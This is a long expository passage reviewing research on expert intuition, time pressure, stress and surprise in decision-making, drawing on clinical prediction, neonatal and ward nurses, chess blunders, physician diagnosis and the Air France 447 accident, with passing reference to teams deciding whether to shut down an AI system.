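The largest body of evidence against expert judgment comes from studies comparing experts with formulas. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled studies in which clinicians and formulas had both made predictions about human health and behaviour. By Kahneman and Klein's count, the formulas did better in 63 of the 136 studies and the clinicians in eight, while 65 showed no difference. On average the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate, and their advantage held regardless of the clinicians' experience.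 Clinicians did worse relative to the formulas when the information included an interview with the patient.

The counts of 63 and eight depend somewhat on the analysis. Grove and colleagues report that formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of studies and clinicians in 6 to 16 per cent. The two counts are at the end of each range that favours formulas, but even at the other end, formulas did better more often, in 33 per cent of studies against 16 per cent for clinicians.

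Kahneman and Klein attribute this to unpredictable settings, not to inept clinicians. Many of the tasks were noisy, such as predicting suicide attempts, job turnover or juvenile delinquency. When cues are weak, statistical analysis is more likely than a person to find them, and the formula's consistency matters more. Kahneman and Klein say that no study of this kind has found clinicians missing a strong cue that the formula used. They think people will find simple, valid cues if they have enough experience and rapid feedback.

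Valid cues and practice seem to be necessary for skill, but they don't guarantee it. Formulas beat expert judgment by a wide margin at diagnosing throat infections and gastrointestinal disorders, even though Kahneman and Klein describe medicine as a setting of fairly high validity. They also mention baseball scouts, who had ample opportunity to learn which players would succeed but overlooked important variables and gave too much weight to a player's looks.

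Formulas also have an advantage at the opposite extreme, in settings so predictable that people fail only through lapses of attention, such as running trains at airports. Between these extremes, and especially in emergencies, a formula is often unavailable. Building one requires a trustworthy list of variables, a reliable measure of success, a body of similar cases, and conditions that are unlikely to change. Someone facing a new kind of emergency usually has none of these, so the better record of formulas elsewhere doesn't help. Where a formula does exist, people still have to supervise it, and they tend to become less watchful once it is in use.

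### Nurses' worry, counted

Kahneman and Klein's best case of skilled intuition is the neonatal nurses who detected infections before blood tests did. The nurses saw many infants, and those who were falling ill soon showed it. *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995) used the same kind of interview to study necrotizing enterocolitis, a bowel disease of newborns that killed 20 to 40 per cent of those who developed it. Its early signs, such as a swelling abdomen or hidden blood in the stool, are all likely to appear at some point during an infant's stay in intensive care, even without the disease.

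Nurses looked for clusters of signs. One or two early digestive signs made a nurse suspicious, and she began to watch for signs of infection, such as a change in colour or activity. If those appeared too, she usually told a doctor or the nurse in charge, so that the staff could stop feeding the infant and examine it. If she saw a late sign, such as a hard or discoloured abdomen, she called a doctor at once. Nursing textbooks often listed the signs without separating early from late.

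Militello interviewed 14 nurses with an average of ten years in neonatal intensive care and five with an average of two, and was surprised to find few differences between the two groups. Two years may be long enough to learn these patterns, though five nurses are too few to be sure. The nurses chose which incidents to describe, beginning with one in which they had been right, so we can't infer from the interviews how often such suspicions are correct.

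In *The fifth vital sign?* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019), nurses on adult wards at the Mayo Clinic rated their worry about each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of a shift and again whenever it changed. Over 31,159 patient-shifts, they identified 492 possible deteriorations. Three reviewers who did not know the ratings examined each case and confirmed 380 of them (77 per cent) by majority vote. They confirmed 68 per cent of the cases identified by nurses in their first year and 79 per cent of those identified by the rest, so first-year nurses already had much of the skill.

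The 77 per cent is the share of the nurses' alarms that were right. Nobody knows what share of deteriorations the nurses caught. The reviewers looked only at cases a nurse had identified, so a patient who got worse unnoticed and then recovered would not appear in the data.

Romero-Brufau and colleagues also compared the ratings with transfers to intensive care in the next 24 hours. A rating of 3 or 4 had a likelihood ratio of 17.8, meaning that it was 17.8 times as common before a transfer as when no transfer followed. On an average day 0.15 per cent of patients needed a transfer. Multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio raises them from about 0.0015 to 0.027, a risk of 2.6 per cent. At the maximum rating the risk was 5.8 per cent. The nurses' worry was very informative, but about 94 times out of 100 even the strongest worry was not followed by a transfer within a day. Many of those patients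 were ill and got treatment on the ward, so not all of these were false alarms. But even a skilled person's warning of a rare event will usually be followed by something less serious.

Like the typhoid physician, the nurses may have caused some of the outcomes they seemed to predict. Those who gave the highest rating called a clinician in 98 per cent of cases, and the calls may have led to some of the transfers. The blind review is therefore a better test. The researchers also could not separate intuition from analysis, since a nurse might worry because of a feeling or because of a blood pressure reading. Their results therefore support trusting nurses more strongly than they support trusting snap judgments.

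A later trial tested a system, called CONCERN, that uses nurses' judgment as the input to a formula. Nurses look in more often on patients who worry them, so the system uses machine learning to track when and how often they check on each patient, and it produces a risk score every hour. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports that in a year-long trial with more than 60,000 patients, published in 2025, the system reduced the risk of death by over 35 per cent and detected deterioration nearly two days earlier than traditional methods. The nurses recognise the danger, and the formula adds the consistency that people lack. The score also gives nurses evidence to cite. They can find it hard to justify a concern that vital signs do not yet support, according to *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse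 concern features*, a study by members of the CONCERN team.

### Rare emergencies and simulated ones

Kahneman and Klein's test is easier to apply in hindsight. They concede that nobody could be sure how Tetlock's study would turn out when he began it, and they infer that political events are unpredictable mainly from the experts' consistent failure to predict them. No such record exists for a type of emergency that has hardly ever happened.

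A rare emergency may also share its cues with a common one. Suppose a pattern of readings means a harmless fault 99 times in 100 and a dangerous one the other time. An operator who always treats it as harmless has valid cues, frequent practice and prompt feedback, and is right 99 per cent of the time, but misses every dangerous fault. A sense that something is unusual could alert the operator, but only if the dangerous fault differs in some way the operator can notice.

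Kahneman and Klein still disagree about unfamiliar problems. Kahneman told McKinsey Quarterly that he trusts intuition less than Klein does when a problem is unique or nearly unique. He would postpone intuition as long as possible, and he wants checklists most where validity is low, to restrain overconfidence. Klein likes checklists for repetitive tasks, such as preparing for take-off, but points out that in a confusing situation it takes expertise to tell whether the condition for a step has been met. He also worries that methods for avoiding errors can suppress insights. Some of the difference is temperamental. On the website Edge, Kahneman wrote that Klein was "somewhat biased in favor of raw intuition" and disliked the word "bias".

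Kahneman accepts that people under time pressure have to follow their intuition because they have no time to postpone it, but this doesn't make the intuition more accurate. Klein would never act on a gut feeling without evaluating it, which a fire commander can do with a few seconds of mental simulation.

Simulators let people practise emergencies that are too rare to learn from at work. Kahneman and Klein say little about them, beyond noting that fire commanders also learned from "virtual" experience and from fires they had imagined. Their argument still implies a limit, because a simulator can provide repetition and immediate feedback, but its designers have to supply the cues. The neonatal nurses relied partly on signs that were missing from the medical literature, so a simulator based on that literature would have trained people to manage without those signs. If the designers include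 a sign that real emergencies lack, trainees will learn to wait for it.

In *Using the Delphi technique and critical decisions method*, Saravanan, Jones and colleagues combined cues and decisions from expert interviews with a Delphi study, a procedure for reaching consensus among specialists. They used the result to develop realistic simulations that teach nursing students to recognise sepsis in adults. Only a comparison on the wards could show whether such training lets nurses detect real sepsis earlier. The method also needs people who have seen the emergency many times. Many possible AI crises have never happened, so designers would have to guess at the cues, and trainees may become quick and confident at recognising cues that turn out to be wrong.

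## How much accuracy is lost when there is less time

A fast judgment can be good enough to act on and still be worse than the one the same person would have reached a minute later. People make more errors when they decide faster on less evidence, an effect called the speed-accuracy trade-off. It appears in animals from insects to primates (Heitz, 2014, *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*), and it can be steep. In *Humans Optimize Decision-Making by Delaying Decision Onset*, 13 people did a visual motion task and were told sometimes to be accurate and sometimes to be fast. When they hurried, their average response time fell from 593 to 498 milliseconds and their error rate rose from 2 to 10 per cent.

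### Evidence and thresholds

Psychologists often explain such results with the drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff developed. Suppose someone has to say whether a cloud of jittering dots is moving left or right. Each glimpse gives weak evidence. In the model, the person keeps a running total of the evidence, starting from zero. Evidence for one answer pushes the total up, evidence for the other pushes it down, and the person answers when the total reaches an upper or a lower threshold. The person makes a mistake when noise carries the total to the wrong threshold.

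The drift, v, is the average speed at which the total moves towards the right answer, so it measures how informative the evidence is. The noise, s, is the size of the random movements around that average. The thresholds lie at plus and minus a, where a is the amount of evidence the person wants before answering. *Cognitive Models in Intelligence Research* treats the distance between the thresholds as a measure of caution. The model then gives:

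error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2va/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(va/s²)

The function tanh starts at 0 and levels off at 1 as va/s² grows. The decision time excludes the time needed to see the dots and press a key. The table shows error rates and mean times in seconds when s is 1.

| Threshold (a) | Good evidence (v = 1) | Weaker evidence (v = 0.5) | No evidence (v = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27% in 0.23 s | 38% in 0.24 s | 50% in 0.25 s |
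| 1 | 12% in 0.76 s | 27% in 0.92 s | 50% in 1.00 s |
| 2 | 2% in 1.93 s | 12% in 3.05 s | 50% in 4.00 s |

With good evidence, the first extra half-second cuts errors by 15 percentage points, while the next 1.2 seconds cut them by only 10. When the evidence is weaker and the drift is half as large, getting errors down to 12 per cent takes four times as long. With no drift, half the answers are wrong at every threshold, so being more cautious only makes people take longer to answer.

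Delay therefore helps only if informative evidence is arriving. It can do harm if the evidence is misleading, as when an operator waits for more readings from a faulty sensor. Misleading evidence corresponds to a negative drift. With v at minus 1, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 2 increases the error rate from 73 to 98 per cent.

People seem to keep deliberating even when they have little left to gain. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) examined fast online games between strong players and found that, on average, they thought longest when the gap in value between the best moves was about a tenth of a pawn. The model predicts this, since a small difference between options means a small drift and a long wait. But the extra thought can't have gained them much, because choosing the second-best move would have lost almost nothing. Someone torn between two escape routes may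 likewise be hesitating because both are about equally good.

According to *When natural selection should optimize speed-accuracy trade-offs*, the model is a special case of a statistically optimal test. No other way of using the same stream of evidence would reach these error rates sooner on average, so the table shows the best possible trade-off between speed and accuracy.

*Performance-contingent reward increases the use of congruent distracting information* notes that researchers typically apply Ratcliff's model to very fast choices between two answers, and mentions a task lasting several seconds as an exception. Applying the model to decisions that take minutes is only an analogy. A fire commander does not start with two given answers, and evidence at a fire arrives in bursts. The commander can also get better evidence by sending someone to look at the back of the building, but the fire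 gets worse in the meantime. We can't use the model's formulas to calculate how many errors a commander, or a team deciding whether to shut down an AI system, would avoid by waiting ten minutes. They do give the team a reason to ask what it expects to learn in that time.

### How people adapt to a deadline

When a choice involves several options with several features each, people can also save time by changing how they choose. *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1986) begins with a computer simulation to test which methods work best when time is short. The simulation broke ten decision rules into elementary steps, such as reading a number or comparing two numbers, and limited the number of steps to represent a deadline.

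The most thorough rule multiplies each feature of an option by its importance, adds up the results, and picks the option with the highest total. It took 28 steps on average for two options with two features, and 400 for eight options with eight features. A simpler rule, elimination by aspects, starts with the most important feature and discards every option that falls below a cutoff, then repeats this with the next feature until one option remains.

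Payne and colleagues scored each rule from 0, for a random choice, to 1, for the choice the thorough rule would make with unlimited steps. With a limit of 50 steps, the thorough rule's score dropped to about 0.2 in one of the four kinds of problem they tested. Elimination by aspects fell only from 0.69 to 0.56, and it was the most accurate of the ten rules in three of the four kinds of problem. When the steps ran out, the thorough rule had often evaluated some options fully and others not at all, while elimination by aspects had used at least a little information about every option.

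A quick look at every option makes more sense for people who lack the experience to know where to start. The simulated options came in no particular order, whereas an experienced commander's first idea is usually workable, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with the fire commanders' habit of considering one option at a time.

Payne and colleagues then tested 16 students, who chose one gamble from each set of four and could win up to $9.99. Boxes on a screen hid the payoffs and probabilities until the student moved a mouse over them, so the computer could record what each student looked at, for how long and in what order. Half of the 40 problems had a 15-second limit, and the rest had no time limit.

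Under the deadline, participants opened 17 boxes on average instead of 35 and spent 0.49 seconds on each instead of 0.67. They spent 40 per cent of their time on the most likely outcome instead of 37. They also shifted a little towards comparing all the gambles on one feature at a time, as in elimination, although the main measure of this shift fell just short of statistical significance.

Ten other students had a milder limit of 25 seconds. They also spent less time looking at each box, but there was only weak evidence that they concentrated on the most likely outcome and no evidence that they changed their method. Payne and colleagues suggest that people first speed up, then drop less important information, and only then switch to a simpler rule. This order is only a plausible hypothesis, because it is based on a comparison of two small groups.

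On a similar scale from 0 to 1, the first group scored 0.62 without a time limit and 0.48 with a 15-second limit. Almost all of the loss occurred in the first 20 problems. In the last 20, the students did about as well with the limit as without it. They had adapted after only about ten timed problems, which is encouraging for anyone who can rehearse a decision under its real deadline.

People can also fail to adapt. *When time is money* studied choices in which people could win less the longer they took to decide. They mostly adjusted well, but their expected payoff was lower when their goal was to be accurate than when it was to save effort. A manager who demands care while losses grow by the minute may also get a worse outcome.

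### Fast and slow chess

Students choosing between gambles have no expertise to help them under a deadline. Chess lets us test whether expertise helps, because the same people play the same game at very different speeds. *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* (2025) gives typical limits of three to five minutes per player for a blitz game, 10 to 25 for a rapid game, and often an hour or more for a classical game. Experts can recognise a pattern quickly but need much longer to work out a sequence of moves. If they rely mostly on recognition, they should play almost as well in a faster game.

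*The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (Burns, 2004) examined results from blitz tournaments, in which players had less than 5 per cent of the normal time. Blitz performance accounted for up to 81 per cent of the variance in the players' ratings, so players who are good with hours to think are mostly also good with minutes. This is useful for choosing people, but it doesn't measure how much worse they play with less time. If every player lost the same amount of accuracy, the correlation would be perfect however large the loss.

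In 2003, Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst compared six years of rapid games from a tournament in Monaco, where top grandmasters had less than 30 seconds per move on average, with classical games between the same players at about three minutes per move. They used a chess program to identify blunders, which they generally defined as moves at least 1.5 pawns worse than the program's choice. The grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in the classical games and 6.85 in the rapid ones.

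Chabris and Hearst called this a substantial loss. Gobet, in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, replied that a 36 per cent rise in blunders is small for a sixfold cut in time, and that players who depended mainly on calculation would have suffered more. He added that nobody had measured the blunder rate of weaker players for comparison. Both sides agree that less time makes even grandmasters play worse, but they disagree about what this implies for theories of expertise. In an emergency, that disagreement matters less than the harm one extra blunder could do.

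The count probably understates the loss because it includes only gross mistakes. Gobet argues that top players more often lose games through an accumulation of small errors. The figure also depends on the program used. In *Does Playing Blindfold Chess Reduce the Quality of Game*, Jeremic, Vukmirovic and Radojicic (2010) checked the same rapid games with a stronger program and found 7.21 blunders per 1,000 moves. They did not recheck the classical games, so their figure can't be compared with the 5.02.

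Jeremic and colleagues found only 5.84 blunders per 1,000 moves in rapid games from the same tournament between 2002 and 2007. They think this is mainly because the World Chess Federation had shortened the time limits in most tournaments from 2000 onwards, so players were used to deciding faster. The later players also had higher ratings. Jeremic and colleagues attribute this to a general rise in ratings, but we can't rule out that the later players were better.

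In 2012, Moxley and colleagues compared the move players first thought of with the one they chose after deliberating, using complex positions and varied thinking times. *Is the power of intuition overrated* (eSchool News, 2012) summarises their result as evidence that even expert players are better off thinking. Medvegy and colleagues, by contrast, found that time pressure lowered the quality of other players' moves but not that of the best players' moves. Their top group had only about ten players, who each judged a few positions. At Chabris and Hearst's blunder rates, we would expect less than one blunder from such a group at either speed, so the experiment could easily have missed a real loss of accuracy.

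In the 2026 repeat with weaker players, experts gave moves made under time pressure an average score of 2.32, compared with 2.93 for moves made without it. Raab and colleagues found no significant effects in their analysis of the difference in move quality between the two conditions. They conclude that intuitive choices were no worse than deliberate ones, although moves made with more time scored higher on average.

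Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2017), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, studied positions with no more than six pieces from online chess games. Computers have solved all such positions, so the study could identify with certainty every blunder, meaning a move that throws away a win or a draw. In games with three minutes per player, the blunder rate hardly changed until a player had about ten seconds left for the rest of the game. At that point it was between 5 and 7.5 per cent, depending on the player's skill. As the time ran out, it rose to about 11 per cent at every skill level.

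The difficulty of the position mattered more than either skill or time. Anderson and colleagues measured difficulty by the share of available moves that were blunders. Players with about ten seconds left made fewer mistakes than equally skilled players who had over a minute but faced positions where that share was 20 percentage points higher.

It is hard to tell how many chess errors are due to haste, because the positions players face late in a game differ from earlier ones. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) found a way to separate the effect of time from that of position. They trained a program on online games to imitate human players, including their mistakes, and gave it both the board and the time on the clock. The human players lost an average of 0.60 pawns per move when more than half their time remained and 1.36 pawns when less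 than 5 per cent remained.

Humans blundered on 11.6 per cent of the boards where they had almost no time left, and the program blundered on 11.4 per cent. Dziwniel and Lu then ran the program on the same boards with the clock set to show plenty of time, and its blunders fell to 9.0 per cent. By this estimate, lack of time caused only about a fifth of the blunders. The estimate depends on how well the program predicts the effect of the clock on people, since nobody can replay the same games with more time.

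Hurried players also tend to choose safer moves. *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* reports that they do so because their play suffers most on complex decisions. Blunder counts don't include this loss, because a program would not flag a mistake when a player turns down a promising but complicated move.

### Diagnosis against the clock

Experiments have had mixed results on whether time pressure makes doctors' diagnoses worse. The review *How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning* describes one in which researchers gave 42 physicians written cases and made some of them feel they were falling behind. Those physicians answered faster but less accurately. The review found two other studies that did not show a loss of accuracy. In one of these, 46 emergency physicians and 152 less experienced physicians were either encouraged to work slowly and consider each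 case carefully, or given less time and told to imagine a busy emergency department.

In a 2025 experiment, *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning*, emergency physicians also spent significantly less time on a case under pressure. Time pressure had no significant link to whether they thought of the right disease, a blood clot in the lungs. But with about 40 participants and a p-value of 0.09, the test could have missed a real effect. How the case described the patient did make a significant difference. The disease itself mattered even more, as the position did in chess. Overall, 82 per cent of the physicians thought of the clot, but only 9 per cent thought of the lung disease in a second set of cases.

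The experiments may disagree partly because they applied different kinds of pressure. The researchers led the 42 physicians to feel behind, and that worry can distract people even when they have enough time. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* used a similar deception on 30 emergency residents in Saudi Arabia. The researchers in that study expected the deception to make interruptions more harmful, but they found no effect of interruptions.

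A doctor reading a written case also gets all the evidence at once. More time with the same page is little help to a doctor who recognises the disease, and may be little help to one who doesn't. Time should matter more when people have to find the evidence themselves, and *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* supports this. Participants first answered clinical questions from memory, without a time limit, and got 34 per cent right, about the same as guessing. They then searched the medical literature for three, six or nine minutes.

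| Time limit for the search | Correct before searching | Correct after searching | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 30.7% | 41.0% | 10.3 |
| 6 minutes | 35.4% | 54.9% | 19.6 |
| 9 minutes | 36.1% | 64.7% | 28.6 |

Accuracy rose by about nine percentage points with each extra three minutes, with no sign of levelling off. A few more minutes to look things up helped these participants, although unlimited time to think had not.

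Doctors at work can't always get those minutes. The same review describes interviews with 21 general practitioners about seeing patients out of hours, in unfamiliar surroundings and under time pressure. Some of them called this "firefighting". They dealt with the immediate problem, stopped collecting information, and made sure there was a reliable plan in case the patient got worse. This allowed them to act safely without a full diagnosis. They also said they got little feedback on how these patients fared, so they had few chances to learn which quick judgments had been wrong.

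## What stress and surprise do to attention and thinking

Fear and confusion can make people use the few seconds they have less effectively. Startle, surprise and stress have different triggers, last for different lengths of time and affect thinking in different ways, though accounts of emergencies often treat them as one thing.

### Startle, surprise and acute stress

Startle is an involuntary reflex to a sudden, intense stimulus, such as a bang or an alarm. In a fraction of a second the eyes blink, the muscles tense and the heart speeds up. Attention jumps to the source, and people may lose track of what they were thinking about. The reflex soon passes, but a startled person with a hand on a control may move the control sharply.

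Surprise is a mismatch between what a person expected and what happened. Something as quiet as a wrong number on a screen or a missing reply can cause it. The mismatch draws the person's attention, and they look for an explanation by checking instruments, reasoning and testing ideas. This search occupies working memory, which holds the few things a person can keep in mind and use at one time.

Surprise is often useful, as it was to the officer at the plastics factory when the smoke did not turn white. It becomes dangerous when a person can't find any explanation that fits, because the confusion adds to their stress, and the stress makes an explanation harder to find.

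Acute stress is the response of body and mind to a present threat or challenge. *Acute Stress Impacts Executive‐Social Function* describes how the nervous system triggers the release of catecholamines such as noradrenaline, while a separate chain of hormones leads to the release of cortisol. Catecholamines act within seconds, but cortisol usually takes 20 minutes or more to peak, so an emergency of a few minutes may be over before cortisol has much effect.

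The effects of stress also depend on how people see their situation. *Decisions Under Distress* distinguishes a challenge, which people find demanding but think they can handle, from a threat, which they think is too much for them. The heart and blood vessels respond more efficiently to a challenge. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), a study of US ambulance crews, adds that a challenge can improve attention and movement, while a threat tends to harm working memory, recall and the organisation of the task. The same alarm may therefore help an operator who has practised a response but hinder one who hasn't.

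### Stress in the laboratory

The broadest evidence comes from *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016), which pooled 51 experiments with 2,486 participants. The stressors ranged from watching distressing videos to spending an hour as a mock prisoner of war. Some studies measured more than one of the three functions in the table.

| Function | Example of a test | Studies | Participants | Effect of stress |
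|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Saying whether a letter matches the one heard a few letters earlier | 34 | 1,353 | Worse |
| Cognitive flexibility | Sorting cards by a rule that keeps changing | 6 | 280 | Worse |
| Inhibition | Holding back a habitual response, or ignoring irrelevant information | 21 | 1,085 | Better at holding back, worse at ignoring |

Under stress, working memory declined by an average of 0.197 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.064 to 0.330). This is a small loss, at which a typical person under stress would score lower than about 58 per cent of unstressed people. The loss was 0.303 on tests that pushed working memory to its limits, but only 0.049 on easier ones, which could be due to chance. A written list of what has already been tried may therefore help most when there is a lot to remember.

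The loss of working memory was larger in studies that took more care to exclude people with illnesses, medication or smoking habits that affect the stress response, so the average may be too low. It was also larger when more time passed between the start of the stress and the test. Shields and colleagues had expected the opposite, because people who receive cortisol as a drug do worse on such tests in the first hour and better after that. We therefore can't assume that working memory recovers after the initial shock in a crisis that lasts an hour or more.

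The other two results are less secure. Dang (2017), in the commentary *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, argued that the meta-analysis had misclassified several inhibition tests. In one, people repeat a sequence in order, which Dang considered a test of working memory. Shields (2017), in *Response*, replied that the categories followed earlier research. Until they agree on what the tests measure, it would be unwise to assume that stress helps people hold back hasty actions.

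The result for flexibility rests on only six studies, and the later experiment *Acute stress imparts a transient benefit to task-switching* found the opposite. But a New York University experiment described in Neuroscience News' *Stress Diminishes Our Capacity to Sense New Dangers* supports it. Participants first learned which images came with an electric shock. On the second day, the researchers put one group under stress and began pairing shocks with images that had been safe. The stressed group's bodies reacted less to the new danger than the other group's. A computer model of their learning suggested that stress had weakened an attentional signal used to revise what they have learned. An operator under stress may likewise keep watching the instrument that warned of the last problem.

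Stress can also make people choose too early. In one experiment, 101 undergraduates solved decision problems on a computer, some of them under stress. The stressed students were more likely to answer before they had looked at all the options, and they scanned the options less systematically. How students scanned the options was related to whether they got the right answer. Being able to control the source of the stress made no difference.

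None of these students had a time limit, so a deadline can't explain why they stopped early. Removing a deadline may not be enough to make a frightened person consider the alternatives. Stopping early probably harmed the students' decisions more than it would harm an experienced commander's, because the commander's first idea is usually workable.

Stress does not worsen every decision under uncertainty. *Balancing Automatic-Controlled Behaviors and Emotional-Salience States* summarises a separate meta-analysis of such decisions, in which stress had a significant effect only when seeking rewards and taking risks was a bad strategy. One proposed explanation is that stress draws people's attention towards large, immediate rewards and away from possible losses. Another is that stress makes people search unsystematically, as the student experiment found.

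### Stress in trained responders

In many of these experiments, the participants were students who had to keep a hand in ice water for two minutes or were waiting to give a public talk. Butler and colleagues doubt that the results carry over to firefighters, who face time pressure, high stakes and badly defined problems. People who choose that work may also respond to stress differently than students do.

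The effect of stress also depends on its source. Shields and colleagues discuss one theory that stress directs attention towards whatever is causing it. In the laboratory, a painful hand draws attention away from the memory test, which lowers the score. At a fire, the commander needs to watch the thing that is causing the stress. Narrower attention might then help the commander deal with the main hazard, but also make them miss something at the edge of the scene, such as a second source of smoke.

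Experiments that simulate emergencies with working professionals come closer to real conditions but are much rarer. *PTSD, Acute Stress, Performance and Decision-Making in Emergency Service Workers* (Regehr and LeBlanc, 2017) reviews four of them, with police officers, police communicators, paramedics and child protection workers. Hou and colleagues cite the paramedic experiment as evidence that people can still carry out rehearsed actions under stress. In that experiment, LeBlanc, Regehr and colleagues put 22 advanced care paramedics through a low-stress and a high-stress case and measured the cortisol in their saliva (*The Impact of Stress on Paramedic Performance During Simulated Critical Events*, 2012).

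The paramedics carried out the well-rehearsed actions on a checklist about equally well in both cases. In the stressful case, they received lower overall ratings, communicated less well and remembered events less accurately. Their written reports included more details that had not occurred, but did not leave out more of what had. These errors are a reason to record emergencies automatically, and to be careful with interviews like those with the fire commanders.

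The experiment had only 22 people, so it could have missed a modest decline in the checklist actions. Still, the pattern matches what Hou and colleagues heard when they interviewed 25 emergency clinicians. Some spoke of "falling to the level of training", and some described tunnel vision.

### Air France 447

On the night of 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected with a loud warning. The French air accident investigation bureau, BEA, published its final report in 2012, after search teams recovered the flight recorders from the ocean floor. The table gives the report's timeline.

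| Time | Since disconnection | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | 0 s | The autopilot disconnects. The co-pilot in the right seat takes the controls and raises the nose |
| 2:10:16 | 11 s | The other co-pilot says that they have lost the speeds |
| 2:10:36 | 31 s | The speed display on the left is correct again |
| 2:10:51 | 46 s | A continuous stall warning begins |
| About 2:11:42 | 1 min 37 s | The captain returns |
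| 2:14:28 | 4 min 23 s | The recording ends as the aircraft hits the sea |

In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The stall warning sounded for 54 seconds, partly as a synthetic voice saying "stall", but neither co-pilot mentioned it. The co-pilot at the controls applied full thrust and kept raising the nose. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, slowed and then fell, killing everyone on board.

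The three airspeed displays agreed again about a minute after the autopilot disconnected, but by then the aircraft was stalling. It soon became so slow that the computers rejected its sensor readings and silenced the stall warning. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning returned. At least twice he reacted by raising the nose, and the warning stopped. Like the physician who spread typhoid, he was getting clear but misleading feedback.

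#### What the investigators attributed to surprise

BEA thought any crew would naturally be surprised in this situation. It attributed the co-pilot's first abrupt, excessive movements to the startle effect and emotional shock, made worse by a lack of practice in flying by hand at high altitude and by unfamiliar control behaviour. It did not think this readily explained why he kept raising the nose. He may have been concentrating on keeping the wings level, or carrying out a climb he had wanted to make before the emergency. He may also have had no attention to spare for the aircraft's path, or have misjudged its movements in the turbulence.

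The investigators also gave several possible reasons why the crew ignored the stall warning. Neither co-pilot had much experience of stall warnings, and two short ones just after the disconnection could have seemed false. The display had no separate visual signal for a stall, and guidance bars on the screen may have directed the pilot to raise the nose. He may also have thought the aircraft was flying too fast. BEA listed poor management of the startle effect among the causes of the accident, along with failures in training, cockpit design and the industry's use of earlier incident reports.

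In those earlier incidents, other crews who lost their speed readings at cruising altitude had not carried out the emergency manoeuvre either, and almost all who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. This is a good reason not to blame the accident on one crew's panic. BEA had to infer what the co-pilots were thinking from their words and movements, and it used "startle" and "surprise" loosely. The alarm could have startled the co-pilot briefly, but over the following minutes he was more likely affected by unresolved surprise and stress.

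#### What the crew could and could not do

The co-pilot said "I have the controls" as soon as the autopilot disconnected, which BEA describes as a normal, learned reflex. The crew had much more trouble when they had to explain, recall or reconsider something. The other co-pilot read out the fault messages in a disorganised way, and neither man made his intentions clear. Both had practised an unreliable-airspeed emergency in a simulator, one about four months earlier and the other about six, but neither called for the procedure. The simulator exercise had not included the many fault messages that appeared that night.

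One rehearsed response may even have made things worse. The stall procedure for take-off includes a nose-up angle of 12.5 degrees. BEA thought the co-pilot might have remembered this figure and held on to it, forgetting that it applied to a different phase of flight. People rehearsing an emergency action therefore need to practise recognising when it applies as well as carrying it out.

The captain had not experienced the shock of the first minute, but when he returned he did not recognise the stall either. He had missed the events that led to it, and the warning was now starting and stopping. One co-pilot told him that they had "tried everything". To understand the situation, the captain would have had to ask the co-pilots what had happened, but the urgency and the stress in his colleague's voice made this difficult.

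### Practising for surprise

BEA criticised simulator training in which pilots know which failure is coming. The press release *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes a study of this problem by Steve Casner, a NASA psychologist, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams. They put 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and gave them three emergencies from their regular training: a stall, a sudden change in the wind near the ground, and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots responded well and consistently when the emergencies came in the familiar form, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the same emergencies came unexpectedly. Passing a predictable test is therefore weak evidence that someone will cope with a real emergency.

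Stress-exposure training aims to help people perform better when they are afraid. Trainees learn how stress is likely to affect them, practise ways of controlling it, and then do their task under gradually increasing stress. In 1996, Saunders, Driskell, Johnston and Salas pooled 37 studies of a closely related method, stress inoculation training, with 1,837 participants in total, and found that it reduced anxiety and improved performance under stress. But a calmer operator may still be wrong about what caused an alarm, so this training does not solve the problem of surprise.

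An experiment at Delft University of Technology tested whether less predictable practice helps with that. Twenty airline pilots used a simulator of a light twin-propeller aircraft, a type most of them did not normally fly. Each made 14 short practice runs with engine or rudder failures, totalling about half an hour. Ten pilots practised each type of failure in a block and knew in advance what would fail and how to respond. The other ten got the failures in mixed order and with varying details. Before each new pair of runs, they knew only that something would go wrong. This second group took longer to identify the failures during practice.

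All 20 pilots then faced a combination of problems that none of them had practised. One engine lost most of its power during take-off, and later the rudder became much less effective. To land safely, the pilots had to apply what they had learned about uneven thrust and low speed. Nine of the ten pilots whose practice had been unpredictable landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten whose practice had been predictable. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control, and three in that group responded to a loss of roll control by adding power, which made it worse.

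The difference in successful landings was 70 percentage points. Because the groups were so small, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 27 to 87 points, so the benefit was probably real but its size is very uncertain. The pilots who had practised unpredictably also found the failures easier to understand (an average rating of 3.95 out of 5, against 3.10 for the other pilots, a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations) and less surprising (2.50 against 3.10). The researchers tested them soon after practice, so we don't know whether the advantage would last for months.

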